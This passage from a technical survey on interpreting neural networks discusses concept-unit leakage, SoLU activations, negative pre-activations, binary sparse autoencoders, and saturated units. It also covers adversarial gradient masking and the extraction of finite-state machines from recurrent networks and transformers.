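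Joint training can even make concept units carry information about a concept that has no unit of its own. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to predict whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no properties were true, but gave it concept units for only two of them. When those two disagree, the answer depends entirely on the third, so even perfect values for the two concepts would give only 75 per cent accuracy. The model scored over 90 per cent. Each concept unit still detected its own concept very well, with an AUC of at least 0.97, but it also predicted the missing property with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher output than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.)

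*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that models need some leakage if the chosen concepts do not fully determine the label. On a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model designed to prevent leakage was 47.6 per cent accurate. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units in its bottleneck reached 73.3 per cent and estimated the concepts almost as well. Espinosa Zarlenga also penalised the model during training for mistakes it made when given the true concepts, so correcting a wrong concept by hand still improved its answers.

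This is a good argument for passing extra information to the second network, but separate units can carry that information instead of the exact values of the concept units. Adding separate units does not guarantee that the concept units will encode only their own concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a free unit for the missing third property, the two concept units still predicted that property with an AUC of nearly 0.7.

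### Features kept in small activations

Concept units are designed to have a meaning, unlike most units in a language model. One explanation for polysemantic units is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. This works if only a few features are active at a time.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this with a new activation function, SoLU, which multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax share among the units of the layer, so large values suppress small ones. For example, pre-activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. The function also shrinks a feature that is spread thinly over many units, which favors assigning the feature to a single unit during training.

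With SoLU alone, language models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalization after SoLU. This step subtracts the average of the layer's outputs from each output and divides the result by their standard deviation. Performance returned to normal in models with up to about 50 billion parameters.

However, normalization can undo the suppression. Pre-activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give SoLU outputs of 0.37, 0.37, 0 and 0, while 4, 4, 0 and 0 give 1.96, 1.96, 0 and 0. Normalization turns both sets into 1, 1, −1 and −1, before any learned scaling. Someone reading the SoLU outputs would see a weak response and a strong one, but the next layer receives the same values in both cases.

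Elhage and colleagues measured interpretability by showing evaluators the text that activated a unit most strongly, without revealing which model the unit came from. A unit counted as interpretable if the evaluator found, within a minute or two, one rule that explained at least 80 per cent of these activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of such units from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model, it raised the share only from 33 to 42 per cent.

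The evaluators saw only strong activations, so these figures do not show whether weak ones have the same meaning. One author therefore sorted about a thousand activations of a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, weak activations were much more likely than strong ones to come from unrelated text. He knew which examples were which, so the check was informal. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a unit can have one meaning at high activations and several at low ones.

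"Softmax Linear Units" treats the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that the network needs the features SoLU suppresses. But normalization was originally added because it makes training easier, and that might account for part of the recovery.

### Negative values and syntax

A rectifier outputs zero for every negative pre-activation, but GELU outputs −0.154 at a pre-activation of −0.5 and −0.004 at −3, so the next layer receives different values in the two cases. Many researchers still treat a negative pre-activation as "off", even in models that use GELU or SiLU.

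Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether language models use these values. They ranked the units in each feed-forward layer by how much the distribution of each unit's pre-activations differs from a normal curve. In the highest-ranked units, they replaced every negative pre-activation with 0, as a rectifier would.

Kong and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model has for the next token. Changing the top 2 per cent of units in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and changing the top 5 per cent doubled that of Qwen3 8B. The same change to randomly chosen units did far less harm. To match the effect of altering the top 1 per cent, they had to alter about half of the lowest-ranked units in Mistral, 35 to 40 per cent in Llama and 20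 per cent in Qwen.

The damage also affected grammar in particular. Kong and colleagues tested the models on pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and counted how often a model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Changing the top 1 per cent of units caused large drops in accuracy, while changing enough low-ranked units to produce the same perplexity left accuracy almost unaffected. In Llama, the extra errors in next-token prediction were concentrated on words such as determiners and auxiliaries, rather than nouns or verbs.

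One unit in a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, illustrates what information the negative values might carry. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of similar inputs to which this unit gave very different pre-activations. Many of the ten most extreme pairs contrasted grammatical words such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both values were negative, so a description that records only the unit's sign would show "off" for both inputs.

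These results are strong evidence that the negative range matters in some units, but the intervention does not isolate the effect of differences among negative values, because replacing a negative pre-activation with 0 also shifts the unit's average output. A stricter test would replace each negative output with the unit's average negative output, which removes the differences and preserves the average. The comparison with low-ranked units helps, since the intervention shifts their averages too, but the shift may differ in size between units.

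Llama, Mistral and Qwen use gated units, so setting a negative gate to 0 also removes the information in the linear value. For example, SiLU turns a gate value of −1 into −0.269. Multiplying this by linear values of 4 and −4 gives outputs of −1.08 and 1.08, but both outputs become 0 if the gate is set to 0.

Gerstner and Schütze describe a unit in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose clearest meaning depends on this effect. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text and looked separately at each combination of signs of the unit's gate and linear values. The gate value was positive and the linear value negative on 67.7 per cent of tokens, and the strongest outputs for this combination often preceded adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both values were negative on 17.3 per cent of tokens, and the strongest of these outputs came where "again" was a likely next word, such as after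 "once". The unit's output weights also favor "again", so its effect fits these contexts.

The outputs for "again" never exceeded 1.58, while the same unit reached 3.48 and −5.12 with other sign combinations. Since SiLU never falls below −0.28, even an output of 1.58 required a linear value of −5.7 or lower. Anyone who examined only the unit's largest outputs would have missed its most interpretable behavior. Gerstner and Schütze chose this single unit as an illustration, so it does not show how common such cases are.

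### Different concepts at different strengths

A unit that is on for several concepts might still distinguish them by how strongly it is on. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) studied several language models and found that even units highly relevant to one concept also responded to others. But a unit's activations for different concepts often formed separate, roughly normal distributions, with different averages and little overlap.

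NeuronLens, the method introduced in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, assigns each concept a range of a unit's activations instead of the whole unit. The range runs from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations on text with that concept, and τ sets the width. If a unit averages 1 for one concept and 2 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for both, then τ = 2 gives ranges of 0.6 to 1.4 and 1.6 to 2.4. Each range contains about 95 per cent of its concept's activations. A cut-off of 0.5 would count nearly all of them as "on" and lose the distinction between the two concepts.

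Haider and colleagues also used these ranges to suppress a concept. Changing a unit only when its activation fell in the concept's range harmed other concepts, and the model in general, substantially less than switching the unit off completely. Some of this advantage is automatic, because the narrower method leaves the unit alone on many inputs. The separation between ranges applies only to the concepts they compared. Ordinary text contains many other concepts, whose activations could fall anywhere. This may be why most GPT-2 units in the study by Gurnee and colleagues had a single broad peak instead of several separate ones.

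### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the features that a layer has mixed together. It takes the layer's activations as a list of numbers, x, and computes a score for each of many candidate features. A common version keeps only the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. It then multiplies each remaining score by that feature's decoder vector, which is also a list of numbers, and adds the results to reconstruct x. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and the reconstruction.

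If features 1 and 2 are active with strengths 2.0 and 0.5, the reconstruction is 2.0·d1 + 0.5·d2 + b, where d1 and d2 are their decoder vectors and b is a constant. So both the choice of active features and their strengths can carry information. This worries researchers because many features have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active. For example, the Python feature in the previous section activated weakly on unrelated text.

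Quirke and colleagues removed the strengths. Their binary version chooses the top k features in the same way, then replaces each positive score with 1, so the reconstruction above becomes d1 + d2 + b. For the backward pass, they used the slope of a logistic function, a form of the straight-through estimator. Most of their results come from a skip-transcoder, a close relative of the autoencoder. It predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, and also has a linear connection from input to output that bypasses the features.

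The binary versions reconstructed activations less accurately, consistent with the extra loss described earlier. With 10,000 features and k = 32, the choice of active features can carry at most about 307 bits. Storing each active feature's strength with 8 bits of precision adds at most 256 more bits.

The binary features had higher average F1 scores for interpretability than the graded ones. In SmolLM2-135M, the binary skip-transcoders matched or beat the graded ones at every layer and every value of k on the main test, when all features were weighted equally.

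Weighting each feature by how often it was active reversed this result, because some binary features were active very often. For example, if 99 features are each active on 0.1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9, and one is active on 50 per cent and scores 0.3, the unweighted average is 0.89. The weighted average is 0.40, because the frequent feature accounts for more than four-fifths of all activations.

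The reversal may not hold for larger models. Quirke and colleagues also tested the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, and its binary features did better both with and without weighting. The "token" and "passage" scores in the table measure how well a description predicts which tokens or passages activate a feature.

| F1 score in the 1.7-billion-parameter model | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
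| Token, every feature equal | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Passage, every feature equal | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Token, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Passage, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

These figures come from a single training run, while those for the smaller model are averages over three. One run is too little evidence to overturn the smaller model's result, but it shows that the reversal does not always happen.

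In another test, simple classifiers learned to recognize concepts from just a few features. Even in the smaller model, classifiers that used binary features were more accurate at three of the four layers, for example 66.9 against 60.3 per cent at layer 9. The binary versions therefore had some very useful individual features, despite their low average interpretability.

The hard-to-interpret features also affected the model's performance. Quirke and colleagues sorted the binary features of one layer by interpretability score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and removed one group at a time. The two most interpretable groups had a larger effect on the model's loss than the others, which all had about the same effect.

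### Is polysemanticity ineliminable?

Quirke and colleagues concluded that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate from neural activations, because uninterpretable information seemed to move from weak activations to frequent features. They stressed that they could not prove this conclusion. If they are right, no list of separately meaningful features can fully describe a network. They compare this idea to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that the mind is an irreducible whole, not an assembly of logical atoms.

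One alternative explanation is that binary features are bad at representing quantities. Suppose a network tracks how deeply a line of code is indented, from 0 to 7 levels, by multiplying one decoder vector by the depth. A binary transcoder can reproduce this exactly with three features, whose decoder vectors are 1, 2 and 4 times the original. But the first feature is on at depths 1, 3, 5 and 7. If every depth were equally common, it would fire half the time and have no obvious meaning, even though the network's original representation of depth was not polysemantic.

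Seven features of the form "at least this deep" would be easy to interpret, but they could use up to seven of the k available places. The compact code needs at most three, so it works better under a tight limit on active features. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that continuous values suit some concepts better, and suggest combining binary and graded features in one model.

Training difficulties are another possible cause. When Quirke and colleagues trained binary autoencoders with Adam, a standard optimizer, almost all the features fell out of use, so the researchers had to switch to another. Even then, many features in some of their models were never active. The straight-through estimator uses an invented slope, so training may settle on frequent features when a better solution exists.

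*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* reports a binary design without frequent features. Its training loss includes a penalty of −p log₂ p for each feature, where p is the share of examples in a batch on which the feature is active. The penalty is 0.5 for a feature that is on half the time and 0.07 for one that is on 1 per cent of the time. A second penalty discourages features from switching on together. The paper reports that this design yields more interpretable features than any of the graded methods it was compared with. It attributes the absence of frequent features partly to these penalties and partly to rescaling activations by how informative they are, so training may not be the only cause.

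This result is evidence against the idea that binary features must include frequent, meaningless ones. But the same paper offers a way to combine several binary features into one graded number, to reduce how much information rounding loses. Quirke and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt to discourage frequent features with an extra loss term, which its developers did not find especially promising.

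Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman introduced codebook features in 2023. As Quirke and colleagues describe them, these are binary bottlenecks inside the language model itself, and the model continues training with them in place. Each bottleneck selects the k features whose vectors are closest in direction to the layer's activations, regardless of the activations' size. The resulting features were highly interpretable and could be used to steer the model. A model with a codebook can adjust its later layers to the codes, whereas an autoencoder has to represent activations that developed without any binary restriction. Some of the difficulty Quirke and colleagues had may therefore come from converting an already trained, graded network into binary features.

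Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, in one small model, banning graded strengths did not remove the hard-to-interpret information, and frequent features may carry it instead. Researchers could test whether polysemanticity is the cause by training a binary coder on artificial activations built from known features, each with one meaning and a graded strength. If frequent, meaningless features appeared there too, the binary code would be producing them.

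### Saturated networks that only seemed robust

Rounding can also hide information from attackers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Attackers often construct one by using backpropagation to find how the loss depends on each input value, then moving every value a little in the direction that raises the loss.

In 2017, one group of researchers reported that networks trained to keep their units saturated resisted these attacks. Another group replied that the attacks had failed because saturation made the computed gradients numerically unusable. The networks were easy to fool once the attackers calculated the gradients in a more stable way.

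A logistic unit with a pre-activation of 20 shows how this can happen. In 32-bit arithmetic its output, s(20), rounds to exactly 1, so a program that computes the slope as s(20) × (1 − s(20)) gets 0 and the attack has no direction to follow. The true slope is about 2 × 10^(−9), which a program can recover by computing s(20) × s(−20), because s(−20) does not round to 0. An attack that uses only the sign of each derivative then works as well with this tiny slope as with a large one.

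The unit itself may be easy to switch off. If it has 1,000 inputs with weights of 2 or −2, changing each input by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the pre-activation reduces it by 1,000 × 2 × 0.02 = 40, from 20 to −20. The output then falls from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly 0.

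## Reading a whole network as a logic circuit or finite-state machine

Later units can enlarge or shrink the small gap between a nearly binary output and an exact 0 or 1. If every unit in a network shrinks it, errors never build up, and a description in 0s and 1s stays accurate however many steps the network runs. Digital electronics relies on the same effect. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, but each logic gate outputs a voltage closer to the standard level for 0 or 1 than the voltages it receives.

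A logistic unit can work as such a gate. With two input weights of 10 and a bias of −15, it computes "and". If each input is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, the output is within 0.02 of the right answer, so the next unit receives inputs closer to 0 or 1 than this one did.

A unit with weights of 4 and a bias of −6 also computes "and" after rounding, since it outputs 0.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.12 otherwise. But if an output of 0.88 feeds both inputs of another such unit, that unit outputs 0.74, and a third unit that receives 0.74 on both inputs outputs 0.48, which rounds to 0. Both designs have the same truth table, but only the one with larger weights works in a deep circuit. A researcher who wrote a separate truth table for each unit would miss this difference.

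### A unit that stores a bit

In a recurrent network, units receive outputs from the previous time step as inputs. The simplest case is a single tanh unit connected to itself. With a self-weight of 2 and an external input u, its output x changes at each step according to

x(t + 1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)).

Without external input, the output stays constant only at 0, 0.9575 and −0.9575. Starting from 0.8, it moves to 0.922, 0.951, 0.956 and then 0.957. Starting from 0.1, it moves away from 0 and reaches 0.936 after five steps. The unit therefore stores one bit, the sign of its output.

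Near 0.9575, each step multiplies a small error by the slope of the update, 2 × (1 − 0.9575²) = 0.166. An error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0017 after one step and 0.0003 after two. If noise added 0.01 in the same direction at every step, the error would never exceed about 0.012. With the same noise, a unit that copied its previous value would be off by 1 after 100 steps.

The unit can store a bit only if its self-weight is greater than 1. At 1 or below, its only resting value is 0, so it gradually loses the bit.

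### Why robust storage makes gradients vanish

To train the part of the network that set the bit, backpropagation needs the derivative of the current output with respect to an output many steps earlier. By the chain rule, this derivative is the product of the slopes at the steps in between. At the resting value, each slope is 0.166, so after 20 steps the derivative is 0.166^20, or about 3 × 10^(−16).

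The same factor shrinks errors and gradients because a derivative measures what becomes of a small difference in the past. A unit that erases small errors also erases the small changes that gradient descent relies on. A larger self-weight makes the stored bit safer and the gradient smaller:

| Self-weight | Resting values | Factor per step | Largest steady input the bit withstands | Gradient factor over 20 steps |
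|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.710 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 7 × 10^(−5) |
| 1.5 | ±0.859 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 8 × 10^(−9) |
| 2 | ±0.958 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 3 × 10^(−16) |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 0.03 | 1.30 | 5 × 10^(−31) |

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, tested whether training could find such a solution. They used gradient descent to train a single self-connected tanh unit, adjusting its self-weight and its inputs at the first three steps. All later inputs were random noise, and the target at the end was 0.8 or −0.8. With sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the self-weight started small. In another test, they fixed the self-weight at 1.25 and trained only the inputs, and training became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer. The noise in that test had a standard deviation of 0.45, far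 more than the 0.08 that a unit with this weight is sure to withstand, so it could also erase a bit that the inputs had set correctly.

Bengio and colleagues also proved a general version for networks that store information in attractors, which are states or sets of states that nearby states move towards. The gradient with respect to past states tends to zero where the network shrinks small differences between states. Elsewhere, those differences grow, and noise can push the network into the wrong attractor. The result also covers a network that jumps quickly between stable attractors, as it would if it followed a finite-state machine.

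This makes it hard to train a detector together with a memory. Suppose one part of a network has to detect an event and another has to store that information until the end of the sequence. The detector's output has almost no effect on the final error until the memory works, and the memory then shrinks the error signal before it reaches the detector.

The 1994 paper presents this as a loss of efficiency, since training on short sequences before long ones can get around the problem. It also reports experiments with hard threshold units and an invented error signal that doesn't fade as it passes around the loop. Only networks trained with this method or with simulated annealing, a much slower random search, learned to tell whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s. An LSTM's memory cells avoid the problem differently. A forget gate near 1 passes the gradient back almost unchanged, but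 it also barely reduces errors in the stored value.

### Conditions for a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and the machine accepts the string if the final state belongs to a chosen set. For example, a machine with two states can detect an odd number of 1s by changing state at every 1.

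A recurrent network of n step units is always a finite-state machine, because its units have at most 2^n combinations of outputs. A network of continuous units must meet further conditions, which *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* sets out (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network). Each state of the machine needs its own region of possible activations, and these regions must not overlap. The network must start in the region for the starting state. From every point in a region, each input symbol must take the network to the region for the correct next state, and the network's outputs must match the machine's.

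The self-connected unit with weight 2 can meet these conditions. Let "on" be any output from 0.7 to 1 and "off" any output from −1 to −0.7, and let the symbols "set", "reset" and "hold" be inputs of 3, −3 and 0. From any off output, "set" gives at least tanh(−2 + 3) = 0.76, which is on. "Hold" takes every on output to between 0.88 and 0.97. The unit therefore follows the two-state machine indefinitely, even if noise shifts each input by up to 0.13.

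In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) showed how to choose weights that make a logistic network follow any finite-state machine on strings of any length. Their network has one unit for each state and one for the answer. The unit for the current state is close to 1 and the other state units are close to 0. When a symbol arrives, a weight of H switches on the unit for the next state, and a weight of −H switches off the old one. Each unit has a bias of −H/2.

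The main danger is that the outputs of "off" units, which are slightly above 0, can add up. With H = 8, an off unit that receives no input outputs 0.018. In the worst case that Omlin and Giles consider, every off unit receives the outputs of several others through weights of H. With two such inputs, the off outputs settle at 0.028. With four, they rise from 0.018 to 0.032, 0.048, 0.078, 0.18 and then 0.86, so the units switch on when they should stay off.

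A unit that receives only its own output needs H greater than 4 to have two stable values. If we rescale the outputs to run from −1 to 1, this is the same as a tanh self-weight greater than 1. Omlin and Giles report that an H of about 6 was enough for randomly generated machines of any size, but H has to be larger if many states lead to the same state on the same symbol.

They also built a network for a random machine with 100 states and tested it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. Accuracy rose steeply as H went from 5 to 6, and the network made no errors above 6.3. At H = 6.3, a unit connected only to itself would settle at about 0.06 or 0.94, which is outside the 0.05 tolerance used earlier for a nearly binary unit. A network can therefore compute discretely even when its units fall outside that tolerance, as long as it keeps correcting their errors.

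Networks trained on examples often lack this stability. According to Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada, they usually behave like finite-state machines only on strings up to a certain length. But Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, obtained trained networks that correctly recognized strings of arbitrary length. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, found that a network trained long enough can become a true finite-state machine because it develops attractors. Das and Mozer corrected the network's state during training. Their method treats it as one of a finite set of states plus noise, and tries to recover the original state.

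### Extracting a machine from a trained network

To find out which finite-state machine a trained network implements, C. Lee Giles and his colleagues divided the space of possible activations into regions and treated each region as a state. Starting from the network's initial state, they fed in each symbol and recorded which region the network moved to. They repeated this from every new region until they found no more.

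Researchers can form the regions by cutting each unit's range into equal intervals. With two intervals per unit, 8 units give 256 regions, but 100 units give about 10^30. Researchers can also cluster the activations the network produces on sample strings. With either method, they must choose the number of intervals or clusters in advance, and a poor choice can produce the wrong machine.

Suppose a memory cell goes to 1 whenever it reads a 1 and loses 10 per cent of its value whenever it reads a 0. It starts at 0, and the network accepts a string if the cell's final value is at least 0.5. A researcher extracts a finite-state machine by dividing the cell's range at 0.5 and sampling one transition per symbol from each region. The first value the cell reaches in the upper region is 1, and reading a 0 takes it to 0.9, which is still in the upper region. The extracted machine therefore stays on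 forever after the first 1, but the real cell falls to 0.48 after seven 0s in a row and switches off.

### Does the observer create the machine?

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can produce machines that exist only in the researcher's description. One of his examples is a network of three tanh units that amplifies small differences. He started it from 1,000 points in a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps, some of the points gave one output and some the other, and after 50 steps they had spread over the full range of states the network visits. However finely a researcher divides the states of such a network, points from the same region will eventually behave differently, even on the same inputs.

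Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks at regular intervals whether the dot is to the right or left of a line, and records sequences such as "rrrlll". In each turn, the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. Because the wheel can have any speed, these numbers have no upper limit, and a finite-state machine can't compare two unlimited numbers. That requires a pushdown automaton, a more powerful kind of machine. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, even a pushdown automaton is not enough. The wheels turn the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from how the observer divides the circle.

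The unlimited numbers in the wheel example arise only when the observer pools wheels of every speed. At any one speed, a turn produces at most three different sequences with two regions and at most seven with three, and a finite-state machine could list them. A single trained network is more like a single wheel, so the example shows less than it first seems to. But Kolen is right that a machine extracted with one arbitrary division is weak evidence of how a network works. He also accepts that the network's real dynamics may not matter to an engineer who only wants a machine for the task and will throw the network away.

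### Testing the machine with counterexamples

Researchers can test an extracted machine by searching for strings that it and the network classify differently. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) made this search part of the extraction in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They used L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine by querying a teacher about whether a given string should be accepted and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposed machine is wrong, the teacher has to supply a counterexample.

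Running the trained network on a string shows how it classifies that string. To check a whole proposed machine, Weiss and colleagues compare it with a second machine, which they extract by dividing the network's activations into regions, starting with a single region. Suppose the proposed machine detects an odd number of 1s. It puts the empty string and the string "1" in different states, but the single region puts them together. Weiss and colleagues run both strings through the network to find out which machine is wrong. If the network classifies the strings differently, they split the region in two. If it classifies them the same way, the proposed machine is wrong about one of them, and that string is a counterexample.

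This procedure partly answers Kolen's objection. A concrete input justifies every state in the final machine and every split of a region, so the method doesn't add states merely because the researcher chose a fine grid. It can still leave out states the network needs. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the two machines can agree with each other while both differ from the network.

The decaying memory cell shows how this could happen. Once the method has separated the values 0 and 1, the value 0.9 will probably fall in the same region as 1. The method doesn't explore further from a region it has already explored, so it could accept the machine that stays on forever without testing seven 0s in a row.

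Longer test strings would reveal the error, but only about one random string in 128 ends in seven 0s, so the wrong machine would agree with the cell on more than 99 per cent of long random strings. A test that included long runs of 0s would find the error at once. Given that counterexample, L* could then find the correct machine, which has eight states: one for each number of 0s since the last 1, from none to six, and one for "off". This machine predicts every answer, although "a value that falls by 10 per cent at each 0" is a simpler account of the mechanism.

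Weiss and colleagues found hidden errors of this kind in real networks. Some of their networks had scored 100 per cent on both training and test strings for a simple language, but the extracted machines revealed short rules the networks had not learned and strings the networks misclassified. For other networks, the procedure ran for a long time and produced machines with more than 30,000 states. The researchers therefore limited the time or size, and report that the machines extracted by that point still predicted the networks well.

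Extracting a complete machine from a language model would be much harder, because a machine needs a transition for every symbol in every state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even 1,000 states would require 50 million transitions.

### What saturated transformers can compute

Researchers can also ask what kinds of machine a whole type of network can become, rather than extracting a machine from one trained network. The answer depends on how precisely the network's units store numbers. With exact arithmetic and unlimited time, a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can run any computer program, because a single unit can hold a list of symbols of any length in the digits of its value. But a tiny error would corrupt the later digits. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* suggests that gradient descent is unlikely to find such fragile solutions.

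Saturated networks do not include such solutions. They are the limit of ordinary networks as all the weights grow without bound at the same rate. In this limit, simple recurrent networks become finite-state machines, while LSTMs become something close to counter machines, which can also add to and subtract from a few unlimited counters. A counter machine can recognize strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, which a finite-state machine can't do. Trained networks fit this pattern, since LSTMs learn the task consistently but simple recurrent networks do not.

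A saturated transformer can also count, because an attention head whose scores all tie averages over every position. One head can compute the fraction of a's in a string and another the fraction of b's, and a feed-forward layer can check whether the two are equal. Merrill and colleagues found heads in their small models that spread attention evenly and so compute such averages.

Counting by averages lacks the error correction of a digital circuit. With 100 a's and 101 b's, the shares of the two letters differ by 0.005, and with 10,000 and 10,001 they differ by only 0.00005. Infinite weights would turn even the smaller difference into a clear yes or no, but a logistic unit with finite weights would have to multiply it by about 92,000 to raise its output from 0.5 to 0.99. In bfloat16 arithmetic, both shares would round to 0.5. A real transformer that counts this way must therefore fail beyond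 some length, as the nested-list circuit that Gao and colleagues studied did on long lists.

The theory also describes a limit that large trained models had only partly reached when Merrill and colleagues measured them. Their comparison of internal vectors does not show whether the saturated version of a model would predict the same next words. Researchers could test this by replacing each attention pattern with its saturated version and measuring the change in the model's loss, as in the replacement test for single units.
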